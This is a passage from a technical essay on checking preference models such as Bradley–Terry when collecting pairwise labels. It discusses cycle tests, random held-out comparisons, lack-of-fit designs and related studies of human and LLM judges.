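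Large errors are much easier to detect. In the earlier example, the D-optimal design never compares A with C, and the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Moving 10% of the labels to that pair lowers the D-efficiency by less than 1%. With 1,000 labels in total, the researcher would then have 100 direct comparisons of A with C, enough to show clearly that the model is wrong if the true rate is 40%. Closing a few triangles in this way is therefore worthwhile even for a researcher who trusts the model.

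### Disagreement or noise?

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons. Perhaps 60% of people always prefer A, or perhaps everyone wavers and picks A 60% of the time. Asking many people once each measures the win rate without relying on any preference model, but it can't distinguish these explanations. Asking the same people twice can, because people with fixed preferences always repeat their answer, while people who waver repeat it only 52% of the time.

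People may remember their first answer, so it is better to give each person all three comparisons in a triple. In the earlier cycle, every judge had a consistent ranking, so no individual would produce a cycle. If instead each judge decided every pair independently, with a 60% chance of siding with the majority, 28% of judges would produce one. A group of ten would then include at least one such judge 96% of the time. With only 30 labels, the researcher can learn whether to model groups of people or look for another explanation.

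A random test set checks for errors more broadly. The researcher draws comparisons at random from the pool before any active selection, keeps their labels out of the fit, and compares predicted with actual win rates. The average over 200 comparisons can reveal an error of about ten percentage points. High test error can come from a wrong model or from too few training labels. If the error stops falling as the training set grows, a wrong model becomes the more likely cause. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall average, so the researcher also has to check groups separately, such as comparisons between responses of very different lengths.

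Researchers have studied formal tests of the Bradley–Terry model far less than methods for estimating its scores, as Makur and Singh (2024) note in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. If each of n items is compared with every other item k times, the smallest departure from the model that their test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). A few verdicts per pair are therefore enough when there are many items. They also show that a departure of order 1/√n can make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking. With few verdicts per pair, some departures that change the ranking may therefore be near the limit of what the test can detect.

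Their theory requires that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the verdicts, which active selection violates. A developer who wants to use such a test should set aside some comparisons in advance.

### Do preference studies make these checks?

Few studies test whether all their candidate models are wrong, and those that do mostly check existing data. Several study language models' choices rather than people's. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates for LLM judges of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It also notes that three answers aren't enough for a test, because if B beats both A and C, no verdict on A versus C can complete a cycle.

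*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examines the choices of 20 language models and finds fewer cycles in more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions. Some of those cycles come from favouring the option in one position. Among the 14 models left after excluding the most position-biased, the correlation was −0.60. Cycles can also arise by chance. Coin tosses for the three pairs among three options produce a cycle 25% of the time, so a raw cycle rate doesn't by itself refute the Bradley–Terry model.

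*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for cycles in two public training datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closest to using a check while collecting labels. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, collects more labels where that model fits poorly, and corrects or downweights labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. Its combination of people and language models agreed with human judgments 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone.

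This works well if the cycles are mistakes. If they come from real disagreement, correcting the labels removes the evidence that the model is wrong.

### What should happen after a failed test?

A failed test shows that the model is wrong but often not why. The best response depends on the pattern of the errors.

If the errors follow something measurable, such as length, the developer can add it as a feature. A cycle requires a different kind of model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which replaces each answer's score with a vector and predicts verdicts from a function s that changes sign when the answers swap places, so s(A, B) = −s(B, A). In the simplest case, each vector is an arrow on a page, and s is the signed area of the parallelogram that two arrows form. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, give a perfect cycle. This model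 can match the win rates, but it provides no single score for training to maximise, and each answer needs more parameters.

If each person is consistent but people disagree, the developer can fit separate scores for different groups. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this approach to language models' own choices and recovers the consistent orderings behind apparent cycles. Doing this for human judges requires several verdicts from each person and more labels overall. The developer must still decide how much each group counts. In the earlier cycle, there would be no overall winner even if the developer knew every judge's ranking perfectly.

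It is sensible to return to random selection, which at least targets the best fit over the pool, when the errors have no clear pattern or the budget is too small for a larger model. Any repair must be evaluated on a fresh test set, because the developer used the old one to help choose the repair.

### Must the rivals be on the list?

All these designs require the researcher to think of the right rival models in advance. The three-point design at −1, 0 and 1 is the best for detecting a parabola, but it can't detect an added x³ term, because x³ equals x at each of those points. Adding the cubic to the list of rivals leads to the four-point design above, which beats the even spread at detecting either term. But that design can't detect the departure (x² − 1)(x² − 1/4), which is zero at all four points.

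Wiens proved in 1991 that the even spread maximises the lowest power of the lack-of-fit test over all departures of at least a given total size. It has some chance of detecting any departure. In these examples it needs less than three times as many measurements as the specialised designs, which is a modest increase for someone who doesn't know how the model might be wrong.

Developers already know that length, answer order, careless judges and disagreement between people cause problems, so a list that includes them is far from arbitrary. For preference data, the counterpart of the even spread is a random test set, but a small one can miss errors that affect few comparisons. Suppose the model predicts an even split for a type of comparison that makes up 5% of the pool. A random sample of 200 labels would include about ten comparisons of that type, enough to detect an error of about 40 percentage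 points. To find a smaller error, the researcher must suspect that type in advance and label more of it.
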